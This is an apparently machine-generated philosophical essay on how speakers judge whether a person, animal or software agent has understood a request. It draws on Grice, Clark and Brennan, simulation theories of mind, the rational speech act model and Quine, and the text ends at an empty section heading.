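# How people judge that an animal or a machine has understood a request: simulation and similarity accounts

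## What is being judged when we say that a listener understood a request

People usually assume that a listener will understand their requests, but they cannot look into the listener's mind to check. Philosophers and psychologists have therefore asked how speakers judge whether they were understood. One answer is that speakers simulate the listener's likely reaction in their own minds. Another is that they assume others respond much as they do. Both answers start from the speaker's own mind, so it is uncertain how well they apply to different sorts of listeners, such as animals and computer programs.

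When an observer judges that a listener understood a request, the observer is making an attribution, which means crediting another agent with a mental state or capacity. Here the agent is the listener, the person, animal or system the speaker addresses, and the capacity is understanding the request.

Suppose someone says "Clear the old files out of this folder" to a colleague who started last week and to a software agent, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and can open, move and delete files. The folder holds drafts, superseded price lists and some scans from three years ago. One of the scans is the only signed copy of a contract that is still in force. The colleague keeps it without being told to, even though it is as old as anything else in the folder. She works out that "old" meant something like "no longer needed", and that a person who wants a tidy folder does not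 want to lose a contract. Before sending the agent the same request, the speaker has to form some view on whether it would keep the contract too.

To understand a request, as the term is used here, is to grasp what the speaker wants done well enough to tell, across varied cases, what would and would not satisfy it. A listener who keeps the contract but throws away the only photographs of a damaged delivery may have learned something about contracts without understanding the request. The definition rightly allows for degrees of understanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) is a psychological account of how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. It assumes that understanding is never perfect and that the parties aim at a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A rough grasp is enough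 if the firm has a backup of everything in the folder, but the criterion is much higher if the folder holds the only signed contract.

### Compliance, luck and consciousness

A listener can understand a request and still refuse it. The colleague may see exactly what the speaker wants but decline because she thinks the folder belongs to the legal department.

A listener can also do the right thing without understanding. Imagine that the agent deletes whatever nobody has opened for two years, and that somebody happened to open the contract last month. The contract survives only because of that coincidence. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, describe a relevant distinction from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between behaviour that merely conforms to a rule, as a bee's dance does, and behaviour that obeys a rule by intentionally meeting its demands. Between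 these, Sellars placed pattern-governed behaviour, in which a community trains learners by selective reinforcement until they respond as the rule requires, well before they could state it. The definition of understanding allows for this middle case. A small child or a trained dog may sort the cases correctly without being able to state the standard, and this counts as understanding as long as they still sort correctly when the cases change.

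Whether the listener is conscious is a separate question. In *Deflating Deflationism*, which examines arguments against crediting AI chat systems with minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish states that can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding terms", such as knowledge and belief, from demanding ones such as felt experience, about which they advise more caution. Understanding a request, as defined above, belongs with the undemanding states, since the test is what the listener can tell apart. Paul Horwich's theory of meaning, as Janović and Babič present it, goes further: using a word rightly requires the ability to use it roughly as the community does, but no particular inner state. Someone who thinks that nothing can grasp anything without experience will object to the word "grasp", but can still ask whether the agent would tell the contract from the drafts.

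### Grice on requests

The standard analysis of what a speaker does in making a request comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice wanted to distinguish the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which a person means something by a word or gesture. In one example, a speaker wants a very avaricious man to leave the room. The speaker could throw a pound note out of the window, and the man would go after it. But the speaker would not mean anything by throwing it, because the man's recognition of the speaker's purpose plays no part in getting him to leave. Pointing to the door does mean something, because the speaker intends that recognition to help get the man to leave. Grice's distinction also separates a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way from one who waves it down.

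Applied to a request, the analysis gives the speaker three intentions:

1. that the listener do a certain thing;
2. that the listener recognise intention 1;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the listener's reason for doing it.

The third includes the word "reason" because recognition has to give the listener a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as the sign that the speaker wants him to blush. Recognition produces the effect, but Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything, because the man cannot control his blushing. The colleague, by contrast, clears the folder because the speaker has asked her to. On this analysis, a speaker who believes that typed words merely set the agent going, as a key starts an engine, is operating a machine and not making a request of it, though that speaker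 will still want to know whether the contract is safe.

Grice explained what it is to mean something by an utterance, but not what it is to understand one. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, partly filled this gap. He first added a fourth intention to Grice's three, that the listener recognise the second. This rules out a case in which someone plants evidence while knowing that the other person is secretly watching, which meets Grice's three conditions even though the person planting the evidence isn't openly telling the watcher anything. Strawson then proposed that a listener must recognise the speaker's intentions to understand an utterance correctly. He noted that a listener who does so may still not respond as the speaker wants, as with the colleague who refuses.

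Strawson also observed that "Don't go" can be a request, an entreaty or an order. Someone making an entreaty wants the listener to recognise the attitude behind the wish, such as desperation. Someone giving an order wants the listener to recognise that certain social rules apply and that refusal may have consequences. A listener can therefore know which action is meant and still misunderstand the speaker. For example, a new colleague could know precisely which files to delete but mistake a passing suggestion for an instruction from a superior.

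On the definition used here, a listener understands a request if it can tell what would satisfy the speaker. This leaves open whether the listener must also have thoughts about the speaker's intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie. The child communicates well enough, but it is hard to believe that the child intends the parent to recognise an intention and to act partly on that recognition. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, objects to the Gricean theory of communication as a whole.

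### What a speaker may expect

Grice thinks that a speaker who intends the listener's recognition of their intention to play a part in the response must assume there is "some chance" that it will. People don't seriously make requests of a filing cabinet, for example. Someone who makes a request therefore has some expectation that the listener will understand it.

But "some chance" is very little. A traveller who asks for directions in a language the passer-by probably does not speak is still making a request. Going to lunch while the agent works through the folder requires a much stronger expectation, and that expectation needs support.

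Part of the support comes from how people settle what a speaker meant. According to Grice, they assume the speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, unless they have good reason to think otherwise, and they use the context to choose between possible meanings. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. The meaning of "old" in the folder request also depends on context. The speaker can reasonably expect the listener to interpret it correctly to the extent that the listener shares the usage and can see the purpose of the request. It is reasonable to expect the new colleague to keep a signed contract, because she knows what contracts are for, but not to know that drafts with a "B" in the file name are still live, if only this office names files that way.

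The speaker also doesn't need to be sure in advance that the listener will understand. In Clark and Brennan's model, the speaker presents an utterance on the assumption that, if the listener gives evidence of a certain strength, the speaker can believe that the listener has understood. This relies on misunderstandings showing up in time to be corrected. They often do in conversation, but something permanently deleted by mistake can't be restored. Before relying on later correction, a speaker should therefore consider whether a mistake could be undone.

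### Before the reply and after it

Clark and Brennan divide every contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded exchange they discuss, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then says no. Clark and Brennan hold that although Alan had already uttered the question, he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara cleared up the last few words.

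They hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. The most common forms are continued attention, acknowledgements such as a nod or "uh huh", and a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. Some forms are stronger evidence than others. The speaker learns much more about whether the colleague has understood what to do with the contract if she replies "I'll leave anything signed, shall I?" than if she says "sure".

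Before the listener replies, the speaker has none of this evidence and must predict whether the listener will understand from what they know of the listener and the situation. This is when speakers rely most on their own minds as a guide. After the reply, the speaker is interpreting evidence and has to consider what other than understanding could have produced it.

Grzankowski and colleagues show why the second task is not trivial with the case of a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated or memorised answers to questions that had come up before. An agent that correctly clears one folder is open to the same suspicion. Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against reading too much into failure. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, have had trouble counting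 the r's in "strawberry", usually because they take in text in chunks and have no direct access to single letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. Similarly, an agent that deletes the contract because it could not read the scan has failed at something, but it may still have understood the request.

### Language models and the dispute about them

The software agent in the example would today most likely run on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Whether such systems understand language at all is in dispute, and Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five. The first is that the models handle only the forms of words. The second is that they have inferential semantics, a command of how expressions bear on one another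 (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), but not referential semantics, the tie between words and things. The other three grant reference as well but disagree about its source. It could be a structure inside the model that mirrors how other representations of the world are organised, the model's place in a chain of communication that leads back to human speakers, or feedback from people in conversation, which would limit reference to chatbots. Søgaard argues for a sixth view, that both models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics, from internal and external sources. Leighton holds that the models lack intentions but take part in linguistic practice, since they adjust under correction and other people can build on what they produce. The opponents Leighton cites include Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that the output is literally meaningless. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest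 position that ordinary behaviour gives some reason to credit a model with knowledge or belief, though further evidence can defeat that reason. The folder example poses a narrower problem than most of these authors address, because a philosopher who denies that the model's words mean anything to it might still expect it to keep the contract.

### How people judge, and what would justify them

What causes people to think that a listener has understood is a separate question from whether they have grounds for thinking so. The speaker may trust the new colleague because she nodded briskly and reminds them of themselves at that age, which explains the trust but does little to justify it. The same speaker may have excellent grounds on file that they have never looked at, such as a record of ten folders she cleared without a mistake in her last job.

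In the debate over AI, too, how people judge is a separate question from whether their judgments are justified. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the number of people who see minds in language models will not impress a sceptic, since all those people could be wrong. They ask instead whether the tendency is a rational response to the evidence. They describe a familiar line of thought about a human being met face to face: I have a mind, this creature acts as I do and has a body like mine, and the best explanation of its behaviour is that it has a mind too. A chatbot provides less evidence, though they doubt that its lack of skin or a circulation matters much. This line of thought, like each of the accounts that follow, can be read as a description of how people reason or as an argument that they reason well, and it might succeed as one and fail as the other.

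On the simulation account, the speaker uses their own mind as a model of the listener's. The speaker imagines hearing the sentence as the listener would, for example as someone new to the office, and sees how they would respond. If the imagined newcomer keeps the contract, the speaker expects the real one to keep it.

On the similarity account, the speaker relies on the similarity assumption, the premise that the listener responds to words and situations as the speaker would. A speaker who thinks "I would know to keep the contract" then concludes directly that the listener will know to keep it too.

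On the theory-based account, the speaker applies general knowledge of how minds work rather than using their own mind as a model. The speaker might reason that office workers know what a signed contract is worth, and that people seldom throw away things they know are valuable.

Simulation is a procedure and similarity is an assumption, and either can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both start from the judge's own mind. A lawyer who wonders how a trainee will take the request can imagine hearing it without knowing the law, and get a reaction quite unlike the lawyer's own. The lawyer has then simulated the trainee without assuming that the trainee would respond as the lawyer would. Conversely, a speaker who never considers that "old" could mean anything but "no longer needed" has assumed similarity without imagining anybody's reaction. The two give the same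 answer when the person simulating changes nothing about the inputs. Even the lawyer who adjusts for what the trainee knows still processes the request with a lawyer's mind, so anyone who wants to rely on the result needs some reason to think that the listener's mind would process those inputs in a similar way.

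## Simulating the listener's reaction

A speaker who asks a colleague to clear out a folder also hears the request. George Herbert Mead, who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago in the early twentieth century, thought that speakers know what they are asking for because they hear their own requests. He worked decades before the modern simulation account, and several of his examples are requests.

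### Mead on hearing one's own request

*Mind Self and Society* (Mead, 1934), which Charles Morris edited from lecture notes after Mead's death, gives the example of asking somebody to bring a visitor a chair. The words arouse a tendency to fetch the chair in the listener and, according to Mead, in the speaker too, who gets up and fetches it if the listener is slow. The speaker usually holds this response back, but it has begun, so the speaker has a first-hand version of the response the words are about to produce in the listener. Mead sees the same tendency in teaching, where it is hard to show a beginner how to do something without taking over. *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol* (Mead, 1922) states the general claim that whoever gives directions to another person gives them to themselves at the same time, and takes on that person's attitude of response.

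Speech is well suited to simulating a listener's reaction because speakers hear their own voices much as other people do. They can't see their own faces, so actors have to practise expressions in a mirror.

Mead contrasts speech with a dog-fight. One dog gets ready to spring at the other's throat, the second dog shifts its position, and the first adjusts to the shift. Mead calls this a "conversation of gestures". The first dog's crouch strengthens its own readiness to spring but does not arouse in it any tendency to dodge. When a boxer feints, however, he has a slight tendency to guard as his opponent is about to guard, and he uses that tendency to aim the real blow at the opening the guard will leave. Mead calls a gesture a "significant symbol" when it arouses the same response in its maker as in the other, and the maker can use that response to decide what to do next.

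In the folder example, the speaker says "Clear the old files out" and starts, in a faint way, to sort the files. The speaker stops sorting at the signed contract, and this prompts them to add "but keep anything signed". Mead thinks rational speech works like this, with the response we arouse in ourselves controlling what we say next.

He admits that much of speech does not work this way. People who bully others are not bullying themselves, and an angry tone does not frighten the person using it. So a manager who snaps at a new colleague can't tell from their own reaction whether she will be too nervous to ask what "old" means.

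Mead's account also depends on the listener already being able to respond as the speaker does. We assume that a symbol will call out in the other person the response it calls out in us, "provided it is a part of his mechanism of conduct". The speaker's own reaction can't show whether this condition holds, since the speaker would hesitate over the contract just as much if the listener had never heard of contracts. Mead gives a reason to expect that it holds within a community. A child acquires a sense of property by taking the attitude that everyone around them takes towards belongings, which Mead calls the attitude of the "generalized other". If people learn their responses this way, a speaker's reaction to their own request is largely the group's response and only partly a personal quirk.

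Mead's evidence is everyday observation. The chair example makes it plausible that speakers feel a pull to do what they ask of others, but in Mead's account the speaker only assumes that the listener feels the same pull.

### The modern procedure

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published an article arguing that people understand other minds by using their own, and Alvin Goldman soon became an influential defender of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), whose 2017 revision Gordon co-wrote, treats their views as a family of theories. All of them reject the theory-based account as the main explanation of how we judge other minds. They also spell out how to simulate someone whose situation and beliefs differ from one's own. For the folder request, the procedure would go like this:

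1. **Pretend.** The speaker imagines being the colleague in her first week, with a list of files on the screen and this sentence from someone senior. The speaker imagines believing what she believes and wanting what she wants, perhaps to make a good impression.
2. **Quarantine.** The speaker keeps out beliefs and wishes that she does not share. The speaker knows that drafts with a "B" in the name are still live, and she doesn't. If that knowledge leaks in, the imagined colleague will spare the B drafts and the real one will delete them.
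3. **Run.** The speaker's own reasoning works on the pretended beliefs and wishes as it would on real ones. It works "off-line", meaning that it ends in an imagined decision and the speaker does not delete anything.
4. **Attribute.** The speaker takes the result to be the colleague's. She will keep the contract and delete the B drafts.

A speaker who gets this far knows what to add to the request. But one simulation covers only the files the speaker thought to imagine, so he has to try several kinds of file before concluding that the listener would understand.

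Simulation theorists say that people first imagine themselves in another person's situation without adjusting for differences between them, and adjust only when they notice a relevant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote. You imagine yourself in the polling booth and find candidate A the obvious choice. Then you remember things the acquaintance has said, or how they dress and eat, and try to imagine being someone who talks and lives that way, as an actor would with a part. When you imagine the vote again as that person, you may well choose candidate B. Holding back your own preferences takes effort, so the theory predicts that people will often judge others to be more like themselves than they really are.

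### Why use one's own mind?

The oldest argument for the simulation account is that it is economical. Stich and Nichols, two of its critics, illustrated the choice between theory and simulation with an aeroplane. To predict how the aeroplane will behave in certain weather, an engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory or build a model and test it. Someone predicting another person's behaviour doesn't have to build a model, because they can use their own mind as one.

 

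A second argument, from exceptions, matters more for requests. One rule might be that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. People see at once that he might not be happy if the dollar fell out of his grandmother's purse, though they have never learned a list of exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they imagine themselves in Jimmy's situation and use their own good sense to override the rule. The contract in the folder is a similar exception. A speaker could not list everything that a sensible person would spare, but might well think of the contract by imagining the job.

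This argument only works if imagined beliefs and decisions behave like real ones, so simulation theorists need a definition of simulation that says how the two are related. The encyclopedia entry says that one state simulates another if it resembles that state and comes from reusing the same type of mechanism that produces it. Resemblance alone is not enough, because someone with a superb knowledge of optics and the brain could work out an image that resembles what Lisa sees when she looks at a banana by applying a theory. The second condition is also insufficient by itself, since a person picturing the Golden Gate Bridge uses their visual system without simulating Lisa's view of the banana.

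The evidence for reuse is fairly good for mental images. Picturing a scene engages some of the brain areas involved in seeing, and some patients with brain damage neglect the left half of both real and imagined scenes. There is also evidence for disgust. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled foul smells. Both preferentially activated the left anterior insula. But this kind of mirroring is automatic, and a speaker could hardly use it to predict how someone will interpret "old".

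Requests depend on beliefs and decisions, and according to the entry, there is little direct evidence of reuse for either. The argument for reuse is that imagined beliefs support the same inferences as real ones. Someone who knows that people in France speak French and imagines that Rome is in France will conclude, within the imagined scene, that Romans speak French. A single mechanism for both kinds of belief would explain this, and a second would not have needed to evolve, so reuse is plausible but not established.

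### From "me" to "you"

Goldman, Gordon and Heal disagree about the last step, in which the speaker credits the listener with the result.

Goldman's model has three stages. The speaker runs the simulation, introspects and classifies the result, then judges that the other person is in a state of that kind. Goldman understands introspection as a process that takes a state's neural properties as input and outputs the type of state. In the folder example, the speaker notices having decided, in imagination, to keep the contract, and judges that the colleague will decide the same. To make this inference from "me" to "you", the speaker needs a reason to think that the two minds work alike.

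Gordon denies that any such inference is necessary. In 1995 work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes imagining oneself in the situation of a certain Mr Tees from imagining *being* Mr Tees in that situation. In the second case, "I" refers to Mr Tees during the pretence, so there is nothing to transfer to him afterwards. The person simulating doesn't have to look inward either. Gordon borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that I find out whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by thinking about the two cities, not about my mind. A speaker playing the part of the colleague can likewise ask "Is this file still needed?" and take the answer as the colleague's belief.

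Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, rejects Goldman's stages as wasteful. He calls them a version of the old argument from analogy, in which I infer your mental states from my own. He proposes that the brain uses one set of facts both to plan its own actions and to interpret other people's, and marks a fact as mine or yours only when it needs to. A puddle in the path, for example, explains both why I step aside and why you do. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the changes.

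Gordon uses the term "decoupling" for the changes an observer makes when simulating someone else. When a man looking at his phone walks into a puddle, the observer explains this by disconnecting the puddle from the facts that guide the man's actions. Gordon thinks we represent ignorance this way. To represent a false belief, the observer must also substitute something for the disconnected fact. If someone hid treasure and does not know that it has since moved, the observer plans her search as if it were still in its original place. Crediting someone with knowledge requires no change, because the observer leaves the fact connected.

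Gordon's account also covers interpreting what a listener has already done. In 1986 he proposed "hypothetico-practical" inference, in which an observer tests a hypothesis about another person by imagining acting on it and checking whether the result matches what the person did. He now connects this with "inverse planning", the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's term for working backwards from an action to the goal behind it. They describe people as inverting a theory of how planning works, whereas Gordon thinks people run their own planning system in reverse. According to Gordon, Baker and colleagues accept that a simulation account would fit their data equally well, so those experiments can't show which account is right.

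The 2025 version explains well how a speaker could forget about the B drafts. The speaker knows that they are live, and unless something prompts the speaker to disconnect that fact, the imagined colleague knows it too. But this also makes the account less useful as a justification. A speaker who leaves a fact connected has not considered whether the listener knows it, and not having considered it is no reason to think the listener does. Gordon expects errors to prompt corrections, which helps only if the speaker notices the error before the file is gone. He also thinks the default worked best in small, close-knit groups whose members agreed about what was dangerous or attractive, and that people from distant cultures would need extensive corrections.

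### Heal on thinking about the same subject

Heal asks the narrower question of how we work out what else another person will think, given some of what they think. According to the critical paper *Rethinking Co-cognition*, her answer is that we have to think about the same subject matter as they do, which she calls co-cognition. To predict what the colleague will conclude from the fact that a contract is signed and still in force, the speaker thinks about contracts and doesn't need to think about how either of their minds works.

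Heal (2009), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, reads the simulation approach in two ways. It can be a claim about how certain abilities of a person are related, which philosophers can establish by reflection, or a hypothesis about processes below the level of the person, which needs empirical evidence. Heal thinks the first claim is true whether or not the second is. She imagines a person whose mind has separate mechanisms for real and imagined beliefs, both following the same logical principles. In her view, this person could still simulate others, even though no mechanism is reused. Currie and Ravenscroft, who also defend simulation, reply that two mechanisms would be a less simple design than one and would make it hard to explain how people combine imagined beliefs with real ones.

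Heal limits simulation to cases where one thought leads to another for a reason. If you want sushi and believe that you can order it by calling a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will call. But if you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects by thinking about what you are thinking about. I need information about the drug. Requests can fail because of the listener's reasoning or because of other causes. A speaker may work out by co-cognition that a newcomer has no reason to spare the B drafts, but not that she will miss the contract because she slept badly, or that a software agent can't read the scan.

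In Heal's account, the speaker doesn't have to introspect but still attributes their own conclusion to the colleague. This makes sense only if the colleague's thoughts follow one another for reasons that the speaker would recognise as reasons. That requirement is weaker than Goldman's, because the speaker and the colleague don't need to have the same type of mechanism.

### Dennett's suspension bridge

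Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what they will do when the wind blows, their answer depends on what they know about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different.

Heal and Goldman replied that a person needs a theory to imagine being the bridge because the bridge is so unlike a person. When two systems are alike in the relevant respects, one can run a similar process and observe the result. Heal (1994) cites a test by the philosopher Martin Davies that helps distinguish the two accounts. By this test, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, there is a separate element inside the person that plays the matching causal role. A speaker might therefore know a great deal about contracts and reason well about them without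 tacitly knowing any theory of how people reason.

Frank Jackson raised the objection again in 1999. He argued that if simulation works because people are alike, the person simulating must be relying on a general principle that people are psychologically similar, and that principle is a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a process can depend on a fact without anyone knowing the fact. For example, salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows what that structure is.

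This seems right as a point about psychology. People may simulate successfully all their lives without ever thinking about whether others are like them. But unlike salt, a speaker makes a claim that can be justified or unjustified, so a speaker who is asked why they trusted the agent with the folder can't answer by comparing themselves to salt. People may therefore not need Jackson's principle to make the judgement, but may still need it as part of the justification.

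### Simulation and association in conversation

In *An Integrated Theory of Language Production and Comprehension* (2013), the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod draw a related distinction between two ways a listener can predict what comes next.

In prediction by simulation, listeners use their own speech production system. They covertly imitate what they have heard so far and work out what they would have intended if they had said it, adjusting for the context and for differences between themselves and the speaker. They then estimate what they would say next. In prediction by association, listeners draw on their experience of other people's speech. Someone who has often heard a colleague end meetings with the same phrase can predict it without ever having used it.

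Pickering and Garrod think people can combine simulation and association, and expect them to rely more on whichever is likely to be accurate. Simulation should play a larger part when the speaker and listener are alike, for instance in language background, and association when they differ, as when an adult listens to a small child or a native speaker listens to a foreigner.

Their theory is about predicting words, but the distinction also applies to predicting how a listener will take a request. A speaker can expect the software agent to ask before deleting a contract because they imagine doing the job themselves and would ask, or because the agent has asked the last twenty times. The second expectation doesn't require the speaker and the agent to be alike, but it does require a record of past behavior, which the speaker doesn't have for a new colleague. To follow Pickering and Garrod's rule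 deliberately, a speaker must already have some idea of how similar the listener is to them.

### Choosing how much to say

Before the listener replies, the speaker's prediction matters mainly because it affects the wording. The rational speech act model formalizes this by representing speakers and listeners as reasoning about each other. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) describe the model in three layers in *How to talk so AI will learn*. A literal listener goes only by the conventional meanings of words. A speaker chooses an utterance by predicting how the literal listener would interpret it. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker probably meant from the choice of utterance. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", her words are literally true even if she ate them all. But Bob concludes that she left a few, because "all" would have been more informative if she had eaten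 every one.

The speaker's layer is the one that bears on requests. Sumers and colleagues describe the usual measure of an utterance's value as the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the intended meaning. Other versions of the model also subtract a cost for length or effort. With that cost included, the speaker's choice follows this rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

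P(utterance) ∝ exp(α[ln P(intended reading | utterance) − cost])

The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. When α is zero, the speaker chooses at random, and when it is very high, the speaker almost always picks the best one.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The speaker can say "Clear the old files out of this folder", at a cost of 0, or can add a sentence about signed documents and B drafts, at a cost of 0.5. Let α be 4. The speaker models the listener on themselves and supposes that the short request would get the intended reading with probability 0.9 and the detailed one with probability 0.99. Because exp(4 ln p) is the same as p⁴, the weights are easy to work out:

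- short request: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656
- detailed request: 0.99⁴ × exp(−2) ≈ 0.130

The speaker chooses the short request with probability 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.130), or about 83% of the time.

If this listener would actually read the short request correctly only half the time, while the figure for the detailed one stays at 0.99, the weight of the short request falls to 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and a speaker who knew this would choose it only about 32% of the time. The mistaken speaker expects to be misread about 9% of the time but is actually misread about 42% of the time. The well-informed speaker would be misread about 17% of the time. With these costs, the short request is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above roughly 0.6, so a speaker could be quite wrong about the listener and still choose well. Here, the mistaken speaker's estimate of 0.9 is above that threshold and the true figure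 of 0.5 is below it.

Both speakers follow the same formula and differ only in the listener they put into it, which researchers using the model have to supply. In the study by Sumers and colleagues, a speaker helps a listener choose among good and bad mushrooms. The literal listener carries out an instruction if the named mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. With this listener, instructions work best when it will act only once or twice, and descriptions such as "blue ones are bad" work better when it will go on choosing alone. The advice might carry over to the folder, where "signed papers matter" would cover files the speaker never thought of, but it depends on a listener who applies descriptions as the researchers stipulated.

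Sumers and colleagues note that most such models also assume that the speaker and listener already know what the words mean. They warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions, and the folder example shows the same problem from the speaker's side. The speaker got the figure of 0.9 by asking how they would take the sentence themselves. The calculation would have been the same if the figure had come from a hundred logged trials with that listener.

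## Assuming that the listener responds as oneself

Mead supposed that the listener already has the response that a speaker's words arouse in the speaker. The speaker who put the chance of being understood at 0.9 supposed the same. Attributing one's own response to another agent is called projection, or self-projection when the response is particular to the individual. Anthropomorphic projection means attributing the typical human response to something that isn't human, as when a speaker expects the software agent to keep the contract because any office worker would.

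Philosophers who defend the similarity assumption disagree about what makes the speaker and the listener alike. It might be their bodies, their ancestry, their language or the way they reason, and the assumption covers different listeners depending on the answer.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), asked how he knew that other people had feelings. In his own case, a change in his body was followed by a feeling, and then by some outward behaviour. He could observe other people's bodies and behaviour, so he inferred the feeling in between.

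Bertrand Russell stated the inference as a general rule in *Human Knowledge* (1948). If an A has preceded every B in the cases we can check, then an A probably precedes most Bs in the cases we can't. Suppose that whenever the speaker has spared a contract while tidying, they did so because they understood the purpose of the tidying. The colleague spares the contract, so she probably understood the purpose too.

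The usual objection to assuming that the listener responds as oneself is that it generalises from a single case. Wittgenstein asked in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) how he could generalise the one case "so irresponsibly". Someone who opens one drawer in an office and finds a stapler has little reason to think that every drawer holds one.

A defender of the argument can cite the speaker's thousands of examples of understanding something and then acting on it. Because these all come from one person, they are evidence of how reliably understanding and action go together in the speaker, but not of how much people differ.

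Another reply is that one case is sometimes enough. Mill himself noted in his *System of Logic* (1843) that chemists generalise about a new substance from very few samples, while in other fields thousands of agreeing instances prove little. Chemists can do so because they already know that samples of a pure substance hardly vary. Likewise, a speaker who knows that people in this line of work hardly vary in how they treat contracts can generalise from their own case. But most of the support then comes from knowing that people hardly vary, which the argument from analogy doesn't establish.

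Mill's premises also limit the argument to creatures with bodies like his. A dog partly qualifies, but the software agent doesn't, so the speaker has only its behaviour to go on. Russell's rule is hard to apply to that behaviour because it requires that an A (understanding the request) came before every B (sparing the contract) that anyone has been able to check. Some agents spare a contract by luck, such as the one that deletes whatever nobody has opened for two years, and anyone who knows of them knows of cases where B occurred without A.

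### Quine's translator

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unfamiliar language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist thinks he would have said "Rabbit" in the speaker's position, so he tries out "Gavagai" when the next rabbit appears and watches for signs of assent. Quine thought that parents do much the same with a child's first words, noticing which way the child is facing and considering how the scene looks from there. *Quine, Publicity, and Pre-Established Harmony* (Kemp, 2017) quotes Quine's remark that we have an "uncanny knack" for this, however little we know about the optics of another person's eyes.

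Quine's linguist also assumes that the natives think as he does, until he finds evidence to the contrary. He takes puzzled looks and irrelevant answers as signs that he has gone wrong. Quine accepted that such a translator imposes about as much meaning as he discovers. Two translators could write manuals that both fit everything the natives do but give some sentences different meanings. So a smooth conversation doesn't show that the listener understands the words as the speaker does.

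Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, traces Quine's attempts over some thirty years to explain why the linguist's guess about the rabbit works at all. Quine first held that a correct translation of a simple observation sentence preserves its "stimulus meaning", the range of stimulations that would prompt a person to assent to it or dissent from it. By a stimulation he meant the firing of particular sensory receptors. But two people have no receptors in common, and there is no reason to expect theirs to have the same layout. Donald Davidson suggested locating the stimulus in the rabbit, which both people can see. Quine refused because he wanted to explain how people with different nerves manage to talk about the same rabbit, and Davidson's suggestion took that for granted.

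In 1996 Quine proposed what he called a "preestablished harmony" between people's standards of similarity. He borrowed the phrase from Leibniz, who had credited such a harmony to God, and gave it a Darwinian explanation:

1. Every creature treats some stimulations as alike, and expects similar ones to have similar sequels.
2. Creatures whose expectations come true are better at catching prey and escaping predators, so natural selection favours standards of similarity that fit the environment.
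3. People inherit their standards from a shared pool of genes, so their standards also fit one another's.

Whatever happens in their nerves, the native and the linguist therefore each see the two rabbits as alike by their own standards. This improves on the argument from analogy because it includes a reason to expect people to be alike.

But the reason doesn't extend very far. Kemp points out that the harmony may cover little more than obvious things such as thunder and rabbits, and doesn't automatically cover grammar. Which files count as "old" is much less obvious. Quine also thought that learning changes the standards people inherit. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a person's sense of similarity as an animal endowment that develops and multiplies with age, until some of its standards come from scientific theory. A lawyer and a trainee who would agree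 about which animals are rabbits may still disagree about which documents are alike.

For animals, step 2 holds for any species whose ancestors had to find food and avoid being eaten, but step 3 provides less support the more distant the common ancestor. A dog asked to fetch a ball probably picks out the same moving object as its owner, but when asked for "the other one", it may be sorting the balls by smell. Kemp remarks that we ought to be able to translate a porpoise's squeaks if they amount to language. That is a good reason not to require a similar nervous system, but it doesn't show that porpoises group things as we do.

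Neither step applies to a language model, which has no ancestors that hunted or hid. Another of Quine's comparisons fits better. He likened people who grow up with the same language to bushes that gardeners have trimmed into identical elephants, though the twigs inside differ. Developers similarly make a model's responses resemble people's by training it on human writing and then correcting its answers. This gives a speaker some reason to expect human-like responses, but only in the kinds of situations the training covered. Natural selection gives no reason to expect them elsewhere.

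### Davidson on finding the same things similar

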